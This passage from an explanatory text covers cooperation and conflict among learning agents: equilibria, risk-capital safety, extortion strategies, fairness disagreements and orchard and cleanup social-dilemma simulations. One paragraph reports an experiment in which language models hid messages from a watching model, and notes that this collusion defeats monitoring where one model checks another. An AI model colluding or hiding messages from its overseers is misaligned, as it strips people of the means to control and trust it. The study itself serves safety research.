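In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium policy secures at least its equilibrium payoff against any opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, an agent that picks each move at random with equal probability breaks even on average, whoever it plays. At an equilibrium, the opponent can't raise its own payoff by changing its policy, and since anything that lowers the agent's payoff would raise the opponent's, it can't lower the agent's payoff either. As Hammond and colleagues point out, designers can therefore make such agents as capable as possible without taking the other players into account.

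In a mixed-motive game, a partner can hurt an agent without gaining anything. In one equilibrium of Chicken, each player cooperates half the time and averages 2 points. If one of them switches to always defecting, it still averages 2, but the other player's average falls to 0.5 even though that player is still following its equilibrium policy.

The designer can still choose the policy with the best guarantee, meaning the highest average payoff that an agent can be sure of against any partner. In the Prisoner's Dilemma this is the reservation value of 1, and only an agent that always defects can be sure of it. Always defecting also gives the best guarantee in the Stag Hunt, which is again 1, so two hunters who both follow that policy never catch a stag.

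In Chicken, the best guarantee is also 1, and the agent gets it by always swerving. But this policy is the easiest to exploit, because a partner that discovers it will never swerve and will get 4 every time.

### Risking a little to cooperate

The tit-for-tat policy cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. Over 100 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma against a partner that always defects, it scores 0 in the first round and 1 in every later round, for a total of 99. Always defecting would have scored 100. Tit-for-tat can't score below 99 against any partner, because a partner that wants to exploit it again must first cooperate while tit-for-tat defects, and tit-for-tat gains more in that round than it loses when it is next exploited.

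Tit-for-tat gets 300 points with another tit-for-tat player, while an agent that always defects gets only 103 with the same partner. Tit-for-tat can therefore gain almost 200 points by risking one.

An agent that copies its partner's last move can't entirely avoid the risk of being exploited. If it opens by defecting, it never gets less than 100 points, but two such agents will defect against each other forever unless one of them risks cooperating first.

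The size of the risk also depends on the game. An agent that meets 100 different partners for one round each loses a point to every defector among them. In the fishing lake, a partner can take all the fish the first time it defects, and retaliation is useless after that.

*Accumulating Risk Capital Through Investing in Cooperation* (Roman, Dennis et al., 2021) turned this trade-off into a design rule. A policy is ε-safe if, whatever the partner does, its expected payoff is at most ε below the highest payoff the agent can guarantee itself. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent with ε = 0 can't be the first to cooperate, so if its partner also waits for the other to begin, both will defect forever.

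ε can be thought of as risk capital, the amount the agent is prepared to lose. Whenever the partner cooperates, the agent earns more than its guaranteed payoff, and it can risk the surplus by cooperating more itself.

Suppose an agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma is prepared to lose 0.01 points, and its partner cooperates in each round with whatever probability the agent used in the round before. In round 1 the agent cooperates with probability 1%, for an expected loss of 0.01. In round 2 the partner cooperates with probability 1%, which gives the agent an expected 0.03, since each act of cooperation gives the other player 3 points. The agent can risk this 0.03 in round 3 by cooperating with probability 3%. If it keeps tripling the probability every second round, it reaches 9% in round 5, 27% in round 7 and 81% in round 9. From round 11 on, it can cooperate every time without exceeding its limit.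 If the partner turns hostile at any point, the agent can lose only what the partner has given it, plus the original 0.01.

Roman and colleagues proved a general result in which the safe amount of cooperation can grow geometrically. The total reward lost by starting cautiously therefore stops growing after a while and hardly matters in a long game.

They then built the idea into an algorithm called ARCTIC and used it to train small neural networks. For comparison, they trained an ordinary reinforcement learning agent and a "trusting" agent, whose training partners rewarded it for cooperating. The table shows each agent's average points per round over 100 rounds, converted to the payoffs used here.

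| Agent | Prisoner's Dilemma, with its own kind | Prisoner's Dilemma, with an adversary | Stag Hunt, with its own kind | Stag Hunt, with an adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learner | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.98 | 0.01 |
| Trusting agent | 2.21 | 0.40 | 3.95 | 0.01 |
| ARCTIC, no initial risk capital | 1.36 | 0.99 | 1.08 | 0.99 |
| ARCTIC, maximum initial risk capital | 1.81 | 0.99 | 2.93 | 0.98 |

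ARCTIC's payoff stayed very close to the guarantee of 1 against the adversary in both games. But without initial risk capital, this safety greatly reduced what ARCTIC agents earned with each other. In the Stag Hunt, they earned barely more than if they had always defected, while ordinary learners earned almost the full 4 points with each other. Starting with more risk capital raised ARCTIC agents' payoffs with each other considerably and barely lowered their payoffs against the adversary. Even then, they earned only 1.81 of a possible 3 with each other in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so 100 rounds were not enough for the near-complete cooperation that the theory predicts in long games.

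The method requires the value of the best guarantee, which is hard to work out in a large environment. It also guarantees the agent no more than that value. Roman and colleagues acknowledge that a partner could still push an ARCTIC agent into accepting an unfair share, as long as the share is worth slightly more than the guarantee.

### Extortion

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed how a player can force such a division. Let s_X and s_Y be the long-run average payoffs of players X and Y in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Using only its memory of the previous round, X can enforce

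s_X − P = χ(s_Y − P)

whatever Y does. The number χ, which is at least 1, is the extortion factor. If χ is 3, X always gains three times as much as Y does, compared with mutual defection.

With the payoffs used here, one policy that does this is almost as simple as tit-for-tat. If Y cooperated in the previous round, X cooperates with probability 0.6. Otherwise, X defects. Suppose Y cooperates in a fraction y of all rounds, so that X cooperates in a fraction 0.6y. Cooperating costs a player 1 point and gives the other player 3, so

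s_X = 1 − 0.6y + 3y = 1 + 2.4y

s_Y = 1 − y + 3(0.6y) = 1 + 0.8y.

X's gain of 2.4y is three times Y's gain of 0.8y, however often Y cooperates and for whatever reason.

Y does best by always cooperating, which gives Y 1.8 and X 3.4, so a learner that follows the slope of its own payoff tends to end up there. Press and Dyson ran ten simulations with slightly different payoffs and an extortion factor of 5, in which Y improved its policy in small steps. In every run, X ended up with the highest score its policy could extract. They had no proof that this always happens, but they did prove that Y gains nothing from having a longer memory than X.

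If X cooperates with probability 1 instead of 0.6 after Y cooperates, the policy becomes tit-for-tat, with an extortion factor of 1 and equal payoffs. A probability of 0.5 gives a factor of 5. As the probability falls towards 1/3, the factor grows without limit, but Y's gain from cooperating shrinks towards zero. X therefore has to keep the probability above 1/3 to give Y a reason to cooperate.

The payoffs of 3.4 and 1.8 are on the Pareto frontier, because they are an average of the payoffs from mutual cooperation and one-sided exploitation. So successful extortion isn't conflict as Hammond and colleagues define it, but conflict starts when the victim resists.

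If Y understands what X is doing, Y can refuse to cooperate. Refusing lowers Y's score by 0.8 points per round and X's by 2.4, so X may eventually offer better terms. But refusing achieves nothing if X has fixed its policy and is no longer responding to Y, having "gone to lunch", as Press and Dyson put it.

Extortion also does poorly against itself, because two extortioners each wait for the other to cooperate and both end up with 1. Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen (2013), in *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance*, found that extortion therefore doesn't last in large populations where successful policies spread, although it can persist in very small ones. It also helped cooperation get started in their simulations, and average payoffs fell when they removed extortioners. *From extortion to generosity, the evolution of zero-determinant strategies* (2013) likewise found that selection replaces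 extortioners with generous policies, which accept a larger share of the loss when cooperation falls short.

These results are about which policies spread, and they don't help an agent whose partner is an extortioner with a fixed policy. People in that position often give in. In the laboratory experiments in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, people played against computer programs. When the games were long and people knew they were playing a computer, extortionate programs scored higher than generous ones. More than half of the extortionate programs averaged a higher score than mutual cooperation would have given them.

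### Different ideas of fairness

Agents can also fail to cooperate when neither is trying to take advantage of the other. The Prisoner's Dilemma has only one obvious way to cooperate. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Riché and colleagues, 2021) studies games with several ways to cooperate, each better for a different player.

In one of these games, a Bach fan and a Stravinsky fan want to go to a concert together. If both choose Bach, the Bach fan gets 4 and the Stravinsky fan gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, each gets 2. If they choose different concerts, both get 0.

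Reasonable principles lead to different choices for the two players. Bach gives the highest total payoff, 5 compared with 4 for Stravinsky. Stravinsky is best for the player who does worse. Maximising the product of the two average payoffs, a third common principle, means tossing a coin each time, which gives the players averages of 3 and 1.5.

In *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, an earlier draft from the same project, Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues trained agents to play this game repeatedly. Each agent used a version of tit-for-tat that works out a cooperative policy from a given principle and punishes partners who depart from that policy. When both agents maximised their combined points, they averaged 3.87 and 0.97 points per round, even though they came from separate training runs. When both used a principle that penalises inequality, they got 2 each. When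 each agent used a different one of these principles, both got 0.

LOLA, an opponent-shaping method that doesn't use an explicit principle, had a similar problem. Its agents averaged 2.69 and 1.34 with the partners they had trained with, but only 1.30 and 0.70 with partners from other training runs. This failure would not have shown up if the agents had been tested only with their training partners, or only in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where separately trained agents cooperated.

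In a more complicated game, where agents collected coins on a grid, some agents mistook a partner's attempt to even out the rewards for defection and punished it. Stastny and colleagues therefore designed agents that accept a list of principles. Before punishing a partner, such an agent checks whether the partner is just following a different principle. If so, it picks again from its list. In the concert game, these agents failed to cooperate only when their lists had no principle in common.

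The drawback is that a partner can exploit this flexibility. The earlier draft includes a version in which the agents first announce which principles they accept and then choose at random among those they share. If both fans are flexible, they average 3 and 1.5, but each can do better by insisting on its favourite concert:

| Payoffs to the Bach fan and the Stravinsky fan | Stravinsky fan is flexible | Stravinsky fan insists |
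|---|---|---|
| Bach fan is flexible | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| Bach fan insists | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

These are the incentives of Chicken. A fan who insists gets their preferred concert if the other is flexible, but if both insist, they get nothing. The disagreement about concerts has moved to an earlier stage, where each fan must decide how flexible to be.

A cleverer policy can't fully escape this problem. Suppose the Stravinsky fan's policy is half of an equilibrium in which both always choose Stravinsky. The Bach fan can't get more than 2 against that policy, because otherwise it would gain by leaving the equilibrium. By the same argument, the Stravinsky fan can't get more than 1 against the Bach fan's half of an always-Bach equilibrium. If each fan plays its own half, the Bach fan gets at most 2 and the Stravinsky fan at most 1. Neither does better than if they had gone to either concert together,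 and at least one does worse. An agent that adapts well enough to exceed this limit with many partners is no longer playing an equilibrium policy, so some partner can exploit it.

The experiments also made the problem easier than it would be in practice, because the researchers wrote the list of principles themselves and the agents knew each other's rewards. Without knowing a partner's rewards, an agent would find it hard to tell whether the partner sincerely cares about equality or demands it only because it happens to profit from it.

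### Would more capable agents do better?

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as AI systems get better at communicating and predicting one another. They are less hopeful about conflict and collusion, which arise from the agents' objectives and so may get worse as agents become better at achieving those objectives.

One example is an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town, so that its user can decide later and cancel the rest. Anyone could do this by phone today, but it would take far too much effort. If assistants make it effortless, many people may do it, and the reservation system will stop working.

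More capable agents may also be better at hiding collusion. In an experiment by Motwani and colleagues that the report describes, one language model had to hide a message for another in ordinary-looking text while an equally capable model watched. GPT-2 never succeeded, GPT-3.5 succeeded 18% of the time, and GPT-4 succeeded 26% of the time. These models are now old, so the trend is more informative than the numbers. Hidden collusion matters for safety because some methods for controlling AI systems use one model to check another, and these methods fail if the two cooperate.

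*CoopEval* (2026) cites two 2025 studies finding that language models trained to reason tend to cooperate less and free-ride more. These models may be better at spotting the profitable move in a social dilemma. The studies don't show that they would still defect if cooperating were the profitable move.

The case for optimism is that capable agents could change the game so that each does better by cooperating. They could search for agreements that people would miss, monitor whether everyone keeps to them, or act as mediators. They could also make commitments that people can't. For example, a program might be able to prove that it has erased a secret. If two programs can read each other's code, each can commit to cooperate only if the other does the same. Neither can then gain by exploiting the other, even in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. *CoopEval* tests four families of mechanisms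 for sustaining cooperation, using six language models and four social dilemmas.

This is a good reply to the claim that capable agents are bound to end up in conflict. But Hammond and colleagues noted in 2025 that many results on commitment and transparency were still theoretical, and that agents can use commitments to make threats as well as promises. Ransomware, for example, works better if the attacker can guarantee to restore the data after payment. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", to ensure a nuclear launch even if its leaders were incapacitated. People would have had little chance to stop a launch, which made the threat more credible and a mistake more dangerous.

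If an extortioner can prove that its policy is fixed, its victim has no reason to resist. If the two sellers could make binding commitments to each other, they could keep the price at 16 even if they met only once.

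## Simulations of self-interested learners

The matrix games and the fishing lake are small enough to solve on paper, but an orchard where a dozen agents walk around, each seeing only the squares near it, is too large. Researchers therefore train agents in such games and measure what they do. In most of the experiments below, each agent learns from its own reward alone, and the researchers change only the environment or the learner. If changing one setting changes the behaviour, they know that setting is the cause, at least in that simulated world.

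### Scarcity and aggression

Leibo and colleagues built Gathering, a game for two agents. A player earns 1 point for each apple it picks up, and the apple reappears after a fixed delay. A player can also fire a beam straight ahead, and two hits remove the rival from the game for a fixed time. A hit brings neither player any points directly, so the only reason to fire is to collect apples without competition while the rival is gone.

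Standard Q-learning keeps a separate estimate for every pair of state and action, which is impractical when the state is a picture of the surrounding squares. Leibo and colleagues instead used deep Q-networks, in which a neural network takes in the agent's view and produces an estimate for each of the available actions. There were eight actions: moving in four directions, turning left or right, firing the beam and standing still. Each agent had its own small network, with two hidden layers of 32 units, and trained it on a store of recent experience. Agents chose all their actions at random at first, and 10% of them at random by the end.

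Leibo and colleagues varied how long apples took to reappear and how long a removed player stayed out. After 40 million training steps, agents fired more often when apples were scarce or removals were long. These differences appeared early in training. When further training changed how often agents fired, it almost always made them fire more.

In Wolfpack, two agents (the wolves) hunt a third (the prey). When one wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a set distance gets a reward, and the reward is larger if both are there. Leibo and colleagues found that increasing either the distance or the bonus for a joint capture led to more joint captures. The wolves learned to cooperate in two ways. Some met first and then hunted together, while others found the prey and waited for their partner.

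The learning algorithm did not specify whether agents should attack or cooperate, and it stayed the same while the environment changed. Peaceful behavior in an environment with plentiful resources is therefore weak evidence about what agents using the same algorithm would learn when resources are scarce.

### From policies to payoffs

Leibo and colleagues estimated the payoffs R, P, S and T by experiment to find out what kind of dilemma their agents faced. For Gathering, they labelled policies learned with plentiful apples and short removals as cooperative, and those learned with scarce apples and long removals as defecting. For each combination of apple delay and removal time, they drew policies from the two sets, played them against each other for an episode, and entered the rewards in the matching cells of a two-by-two matrix. They repeated this until the averages settled.

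The result is an empirical payoff matrix. In Gathering, most of the matrices that qualified as social dilemmas were Prisoner's Dilemmas. The greed comes from the chance to remove a peaceful rival and take all the apples. The fear arises because a peaceful agent never gets time alone with the apples when its rival is aggressive. If both are aggressive, they take turns knocking each other out, so each gets some time alone. Wolfpack produced Prisoner's Dilemmas, Stag Hunts and games of Chicken, depending on the settings.

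An empirical matrix describes the payoffs from switching between two finished policies, but a learner has to get from one policy to the other in small steps, and the matrix doesn't show how hard those steps are. This is why larger networks could make agents defect more in Gathering, where attacking is harder, but less in Wolfpack, where cooperating is the harder skill, even though both games can produce a Prisoner's Dilemma.

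Agents that stored 1 million steps of experience for training defected less in both games than agents that stored the default 100,000. Leibo and colleagues suggest that more experience of the other agent makes it easier to dodge the beam in Gathering and to learn to hunt together in Wolfpack.

### Patient agents attacked more

In these experiments, more patient agents (those with higher discount factors) defected more readily in both games, although in theory patience makes cooperation easier to sustain in a repeated game. In Gathering, the delay between attacking and benefiting from the attack can explain this, because patient agents give more weight to later rewards.

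Suppose an agent collects half an apple per step while it shares the field and one apple per step when it is alone. To remove its rival, it must spend 5 steps chasing and aiming, during which it collects nothing. It then has the field to itself for 25 steps. Over these 30 steps, the discounted returns are

peaceful: 0.5 × (1 − γ³⁰)/(1 − γ)

aggressive: (γ⁵ − γ³⁰)/(1 − γ).

If the discount factor γ is 0.99, staying peaceful is worth 13.0 apples and attacking is worth 21.1. If γ is 0.8, staying peaceful is worth 2.5 and attacking only 1.6, because the agent gives little weight to apples that come more than a few steps later. Attacking is worth more than staying peaceful if γ is above about 0.87.

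The other results fit this arithmetic. If a removal lasts only 10 steps, the threshold rises to about 0.91, and if it lasts 5 steps, attacking is never worthwhile. If apples reappear faster than an agent can pick them up, being alone brings no advantage. Leibo and colleagues found that even their most patient agents didn't learn to attack under those conditions.

Patience does seem to help learners cooperate in the repeated matrix game. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations in which pairs of Q-learners played the Prisoner's Dilemma. The learners cooperated most when they were patient and revised their estimates slowly, and they did so by using Pavlov, the win-stay, lose-shift policy. The payoffs made cooperation fairly easy, since greed and fear were both 0.2 and the gain from mutual cooperation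 was 1. For these values, Meylahn and Schäfer's rule would predict that cooperation dominates once γ exceeds about 0.4.

These findings are compatible because the gain from defecting in Gathering is delayed. The victim also can't respond while it is out of the game, and the agents have no memory of who attacked them. A designer who raises the discount factor to make agents more cooperative may therefore get the opposite result.

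Leibo and colleagues' explanation covers only Gathering. They don't say why patient wolves hunted alone more often.

### Twelve agents in an orchard

Perolat and colleagues trained 12 deep Q-learners in the orchard described at the start. The chance that an apple regrows on an empty spot depends on how many apples are within two squares: 10% per step with five or more, 5% with three or four, 1% with one or two, and zero with none. An empty spot in a dense patch therefore refills after about 10 steps on average, but one in a sparse patch takes about 100. Agents can also fire a beam that takes anyone it hits out of the game for 25 steps.

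Each agent's reward is a poor guide to how the group is doing, so Perolat and colleagues measured four social outcomes:

- Efficiency is the group's total reward per step.
- Equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. It is 1 if all agents collect the same amount, and with 12 agents it falls to 1/12 if one of them takes everything.
- Sustainability is the average time at which agents collect their apples. In an episode of 1,000 steps, it is about 500 if they pick at a steady rate throughout, and about 100 if they pick everything in the first 200 steps.
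- Peace is the average number of agents that are not in time-out.

An agent alone on a small map learned to harvest sustainably. The group of 12 went through three phases. In the first, which lasted about 900 episodes, the agents learned to walk towards dense patches and stopped using the beam, which brought them no benefit. Apples stayed plentiful, and efficiency was near its peak.

The agents then became so good at harvesting that they had stripped the orchard bare by about halfway through each episode. At the low point of training, they collected less than half as many apples as at the start, when they were moving at random.

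Efficiency recovered from about episode 1,500, but through aggression rather than restraint. The agents had learned to knock out competitors when apples were scarce and take their share. Over time, they did this even when apples were more abundant. With several agents in time-out, fewer were harvesting at any moment, so the stock lasted until the end of the episode. Efficiency and sustainability eventually rose slightly above their original levels, while peace steadily declined. Someone who tracked only total reward would have thought the group had overcome its problem and would have missed the fighting.

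Perolat and colleagues tested this explanation by disabling the beam. Without it, the final policies were much less sustainable and the agents often exhausted the orchard. In another experiment, only one of the 12 agents could fire. That agent drove the others away from a small territory and harvested the apples there sustainably. The others depleted most of the remaining orchard, and the armed agent collected more apples than they did.

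Walls made it easier for agents to keep others out and made outcomes less equal. On maps where each region had only one entrance, the first agent to learn to guard a region could take most of the apples for a long time. Its advantage eventually faded if the regions were equally productive, but the other agents never caught up if one region was richer than the rest.

These controls make a strong case that exclusion saved the stock in this orchard, but it doesn't always do so. In *Gossip Agents*, Wu (2026) trained ten independent deep Q-learners in Harvest as a baseline for a study of reputation. Each agent's average return peaked near 67 early in training and then fell to about 50, while the average time of collection fell from about step 480 to step 260. These agents also had a time-out beam, and they spent more time knocked out than agents in the reputation experiments, but their harvests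 didn't recover. Wu's agents could see only 5 squares in each direction, compared with 20 ahead in Perolat and colleagues' orchard. This may have made territory harder to guard, though the experiment didn't test that.

The number of agents also matters. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* reports an experiment in Commons Harvest, a later version of the orchard, that started with one agent and added others one at a time. Groups of two to four agents maintained good harvests in all five training runs, but harvests collapsed in groups of five to seven. This is consistent with the fishing lake example, because each agent in a larger group bears a smaller share of the future loss. The effect of group size also helps explain why knocking agents out can protect an orchard. However, the larger groups contained agents that had already trained for longer, so group size was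 not the only difference.

### Cleanup and Harvest

Hughes and colleagues built Cleanup and Harvest for groups of five agents, each of which sees a window of 15 by 15 squares. In both games an apple is worth 1 point. The beam imposes a fine instead of a time-out. The agent that fires it loses 1 point, and the agent it hits loses 50.

Harvest is an orchard where apples regrow with somewhat different probabilities than in Perolat and colleagues' version. In Cleanup, a new patch of waste appears in the river with probability 0.5 on each step, until waste covers 40% of the river. Apple growth falls linearly as waste builds up and stops when waste reaches 40%. Agents can remove waste with an additional beam.

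The baseline agents learned with A3C, a method that trains a policy directly and uses an estimate of expected reward to judge whether an action did better or worse than usual. Twenty-four copies of each agent gathered experience in parallel. These self-interested agents failed to reach a good outcome for the group in either game. Hughes and colleagues then tested whether an aversion to inequality would help.

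The failure in Harvest fits the theory of the commons, but the failure in Cleanup is harder to interpret. Agents may have learned how to clean but leave it to others, or they may never learn that cleaning leads to apples. An agent exploring at random has to remove enough waste, wait for apples to grow, walk to the field and pick some before it gets any reward, and other agents may pick the apples first.

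The experiments in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* suggest that selfish agents struggle in Clean Up partly because they don't discover the benefit of cleaning. A single agent first practised in a version of the game with a cap on pollution, so that any cleaning made some apples grow. Groups of selfish agents then started from that agent's policy. Their total reward rose steadily as the groups grew from one to seven. Part of that rise came from the experimenters increasing apple growth in proportion to the number of agents, and the groups may still have cleaned too little. But they did get apples, which selfish agents in this game often fail to do.

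### Checking that a game is a dilemma

If selfish agents do badly, the game may be a social dilemma, or it may just be hard to learn. A Schelling diagram can help distinguish these cases by plotting an agent's payoffs for cooperating and for defecting against the number of other agents who cooperate. Fear is present if defecting has the higher payoff when few others cooperate, and greed is present if it has the higher payoff when most do.

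Guo and colleagues drew such diagrams for the nine games in *SocialJax*, a collection that runs on graphics processors. They trained some agents on the group's total reward to represent cooperation and others on their own rewards to represent defection. They then mixed the two kinds in different proportions and averaged their rewards over 30 episodes.

The same two ways of training also give a baseline for how much selfish learning harms the group. The learning method here is PPO. Like A3C, it trains a policy directly, but it also limits how far each update can change the policy.

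| Game | Main rule | Motive to defect | Return, own reward | Return, shared reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | Any coin earns 1 point, but taking the partner's colour costs the partner 2 | Fear | 39 | 164 |
| Harvest: Open | Apples regrow near other apples | Fear | 67 | 420 |
| Harvest: Closed | The same, in two rooms with one entrance each | Fear | 71 | 338 |
| Harvest: Partnership | The same, with two entrances to each room | Fear | 69 | 342 |
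| Clean Up | Apples grow only if the river is clean enough | Greed | 0 | 970 |
| Coop Mining | Iron earns 1 point alone; gold earns 8 each for two to four miners | Greed | 446 | 726 |
| Mushrooms | Some mushrooms reward only the eater, others only the rest of the group | Fear | 232 | 398 |
| Gift Refinement | Tokens triple when an agent gives them away | Fear | 105 | 505 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena | Agents collect tokens that set their payoffs when they meet | Greed | 144 | 227 |

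Selfish agents do worse than agents trained on a shared reward in every game, but the gap varies greatly. In Coop Mining, they reach more than 60% of the shared-reward return. In Clean Up, they get nothing, because apples grow only when at least three agents cooperate. Selfish agents clean about 9 river tiles there, compared with 110 for agents with a shared reward.

A shared reward is a useful comparison, but other reward schemes can score higher. In Clean Up, agents that kept part of their own reward and exchanged the rest reached 1,780, compared with 970 under a shared reward. When every agent receives the same reward, it is hard for an agent to learn whether its own actions contributed, and it may stop doing its share of the work.

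In Harvest: Open, a single defector can do severe damage, because it takes the last apple in a patch and the patch never recovers. But an agent whose partners all cooperate does better by cooperating too, so the diagram shows fear without greed, as in a Stag Hunt. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) classifies a two-agent version of Harvest as a Prisoner's Dilemma, which also requires greed. Its cooperators leave each other alone and sometimes wait for apples to regrow, and each earns about 0.3 points per step. Its defectors stun their partner and take all the apples, and two defectors earn about 0.06 each. The two studies may disagree because they define defection differently.

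In Coins, Guo and colleagues' diagram conflicts more clearly with the incentives that the rules create. If an agent's partner takes only coins of its own colour, the agent gains a point and loses nothing by taking an adjacent coin of the partner's colour. The rules therefore create greed, an incentive to defect against a cooperator, yet in the diagram an agent with a cooperative partner does better by cooperating. This is probably because the defecting policies were trained with other selfish agents and were a poor response to a cooperator. Elsewhere in the paper, Guo and colleagues list Coins as a Prisoner's Dilemma, which fits the rules but not the diagram.

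The diagram can also change during training. Perolat and colleagues drew one for agents that use the beam and agents that don't. After 500 episodes, any agent that stopped using the beam made things worse for all the others. After 3,000 episodes, when more than five agents were not using it, each additional agent that stopped helped the agents still using it and harmed the rest. At that stage an agent always did better by using the beam, so the only equilibrium was for all 12 to use it. The group would have collected the most if seven agents had never used it.

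A Schelling diagram is good evidence about the incentives between two particular sets of policies, but it doesn't establish what kind of dilemma the rules create. We can be more confident when different methods agree, as they do for Cleanup. Greed was the motive to defect for both Hughes and colleagues' learning agents and Guo and colleagues' agents, and *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) found the same incentives when people played.

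### Small worlds with adjustable rules

Researchers have changed the rules of the orchard several times, sometimes by a lot. This table gives the chance per step that an apple regrows on an empty spot, in three versions that all count apples within two squares.

| Apples nearby | Perolat and colleagues | Hughes and colleagues | Guo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
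| 2 | 1% | 2% | 0.5% |
| 3 or 4 | 5% | 5% | 2.5% |
| 5 or more | 10% | 5% | 2.5% |

An empty spot next to a single remaining apple takes an average of 100 steps to refill in the first version, 200 in the second and 1,000 in the third. Within a 1,000-step episode, a nearly stripped patch can therefore recover well in Perolat and colleagues' orchard, but hardly at all under Guo and colleagues' rule. This may be one reason why fighting saved the stock in the first orchard, while selfish agents in *SocialJax* left on average less than one apple on the open map. The studies also used different learning algorithms, maps and numbers of agents, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of regrowth.

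That experiment would now be easy to run. Guo and colleagues report that a billion steps of a simple game such as Coins take less than 3 hours in *SocialJax*, compared with 150 to 1,300 hours in Melting Pot, an older collection of games. Part of the convenience comes from letting all agents share one network, which speeds up learning. Guo and colleagues did this for their main training curves. However, each agent's experience then also changes the others' policies, so the agents are not fully independent learners. *SocialJax* also includes a version with separate networks.

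The simulated worlds have stayed small. *Evolving intrinsic motivations for altruistic behavior* (2018) used a Harvest map of 38 by 16 squares, with five agents and episodes of 1,000 steps. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) uses the same map size and episode length, with seven agents. Perolat and colleagues also acknowledge that their model leaves out the bargaining and consensus-building that people usually use to manage a commons.

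The agents also usually start with no knowledge. They have to discover by trial and error that apples are valuable, that stripped patches stay bare and that others are competing for the same stock. People and language models know much of this before they start, but this knowledge doesn't always prevent the collapse. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models in teams of five, in a version of the orchard where some of the rules were hidden. The agents kept notes from one attempt to the next but couldn't communicate. Teams of Claude Opus 5.5 worked out that they should wait for apples to regrow, and their orchards lasted much longer than the others, but every team ran out of apples before the 400 steps were over.

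## Experiments that change rewards or add penalties and contracts

Self-interested agents do badly in these games because of how their rewards are set up, so an obvious remedy is to change them. A designer can give each agent a share of the others' rewards, penalise unequal results, or let agents fine one another, pay one another or sign contracts. Most of these remedies work when a researcher builds them into every agent. Whether they would work in other settings depends on who adopts them, what the agents can observe and who enforces the rules.

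The table shows what one player in the Prisoner's Dilemma gets under each remedy, if both players use it. For reward sharing and guilt, the numbers are the rewards the agent trains on, which differ from its actual payoffs.

| Remedy | Both cooperate | Cooperates with a defector | Defects against a cooperator | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Adding half of the partner's payoff | 4.5 | 2 | 4 | 1.5 |
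| Guilt with a weight of 1/2 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Fine of 1.5 for defecting, which costs the punisher 0.5 | 3 | −0.5 | 2.5 | −1 |
| Payment of 1.5 for cooperating | 3 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1 |

Cooperation is dominant if it beats defection whatever the partner does. Every remedy in the table achieves this except guilt.

### Sharing rewards

Under reward sharing, an agent trains on its own payoff plus w times its partner's. Cooperating lowers the agent's payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 3, so it changes the agent's training reward by 3w − 1. Cooperation is therefore dominant when w exceeds 1/3.

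But the agent also cooperates with defectors. A selfish partner defects every time, getting 4 and leaving the sharing agent with 0. More training doesn't help because, with w at 1/2, the exploited agent's training reward is 2 and would fall to 1.5 if it defected too. Language models trained on shared rewards have the same weakness.

In the most extreme form of reward sharing, every agent trains on the whole group's reward. Hughes and colleagues object that such agents fit their policies to the partners they trained with, and that a designer may not have access to every agent's rewards. Reward sharing suits a fleet of robots with one owner much better than agents that belong to competing firms.

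### Guilt and envy

Hughes and colleagues tried a different change to the rewards, using a formula that the economists Fehr and Schmidt published in 1999 to explain why people in laboratory games care about fairness. If agent i has payoff rᵢ in a group of N, its utility is

Uᵢ = rᵢ − [α/(N − 1)] Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − [β/(N − 1)] Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0),

where both sums run over the other agents j. The α term penalises an agent for having less than others, and the β term penalises it for having more. Hughes and colleagues loosely call these envy and guilt.

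In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that exploits a cooperator ends up 4 points ahead, so guilt reduces its payoff from 4 to 4 − 4β. If β is above 1/4, this is less than the 3 points from mutual cooperation, so greed is no longer a reason to defect. Fear still is, because two defectors have equal payoffs, which guilt doesn't change. The game therefore becomes a Stag Hunt. With β at 1/2, cooperating is better only if the partner cooperates more than half the time.

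Envy makes this worse. If α is also 1/2, an exploited cooperator's payoff falls from 0 to −2, and the partner must cooperate more than three quarters of the time. Envy can help only if the agent can act against whoever is ahead.

In a sequential game, agents earn rewards at different times, so Hughes and colleagues compared running totals in which old rewards gradually fade. They got their best results with α at 5 and the guilt weight β at 0.05. That guilt weight would have little effect in the one-shot game, but here the agent receives the penalty on every step until its lead has faded. If totals fade by 5% per step, a lead of one apple brings a total penalty of 0.05 × 20 = 1 point before discounting, equal to the reward for the apple.

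Guilt worked well in Cleanup, but envy didn't help. In groups of five guilty agents, two consistently cleaned the river and the group collected many apples. In Harvest, guilt helped only slightly, while envy helped a lot, even when only one of the five agents was envious. That agent fined the others for overharvesting.

Hughes and colleagues explain the difference by what agents learn from each signal. In Cleanup, a guilty agent soon learns that cleaning narrows its lead, because cleaning makes apples grow for the others. A fine doesn't make cleaning more attractive. In Harvest, guilt is a noisy signal of when to hold back, because it depends on who happens to be near which apples, but an agent can receive a fine just as it overharvests. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the guilt or envy signal, its benefit disappeared, which supports the idea that timing matters.

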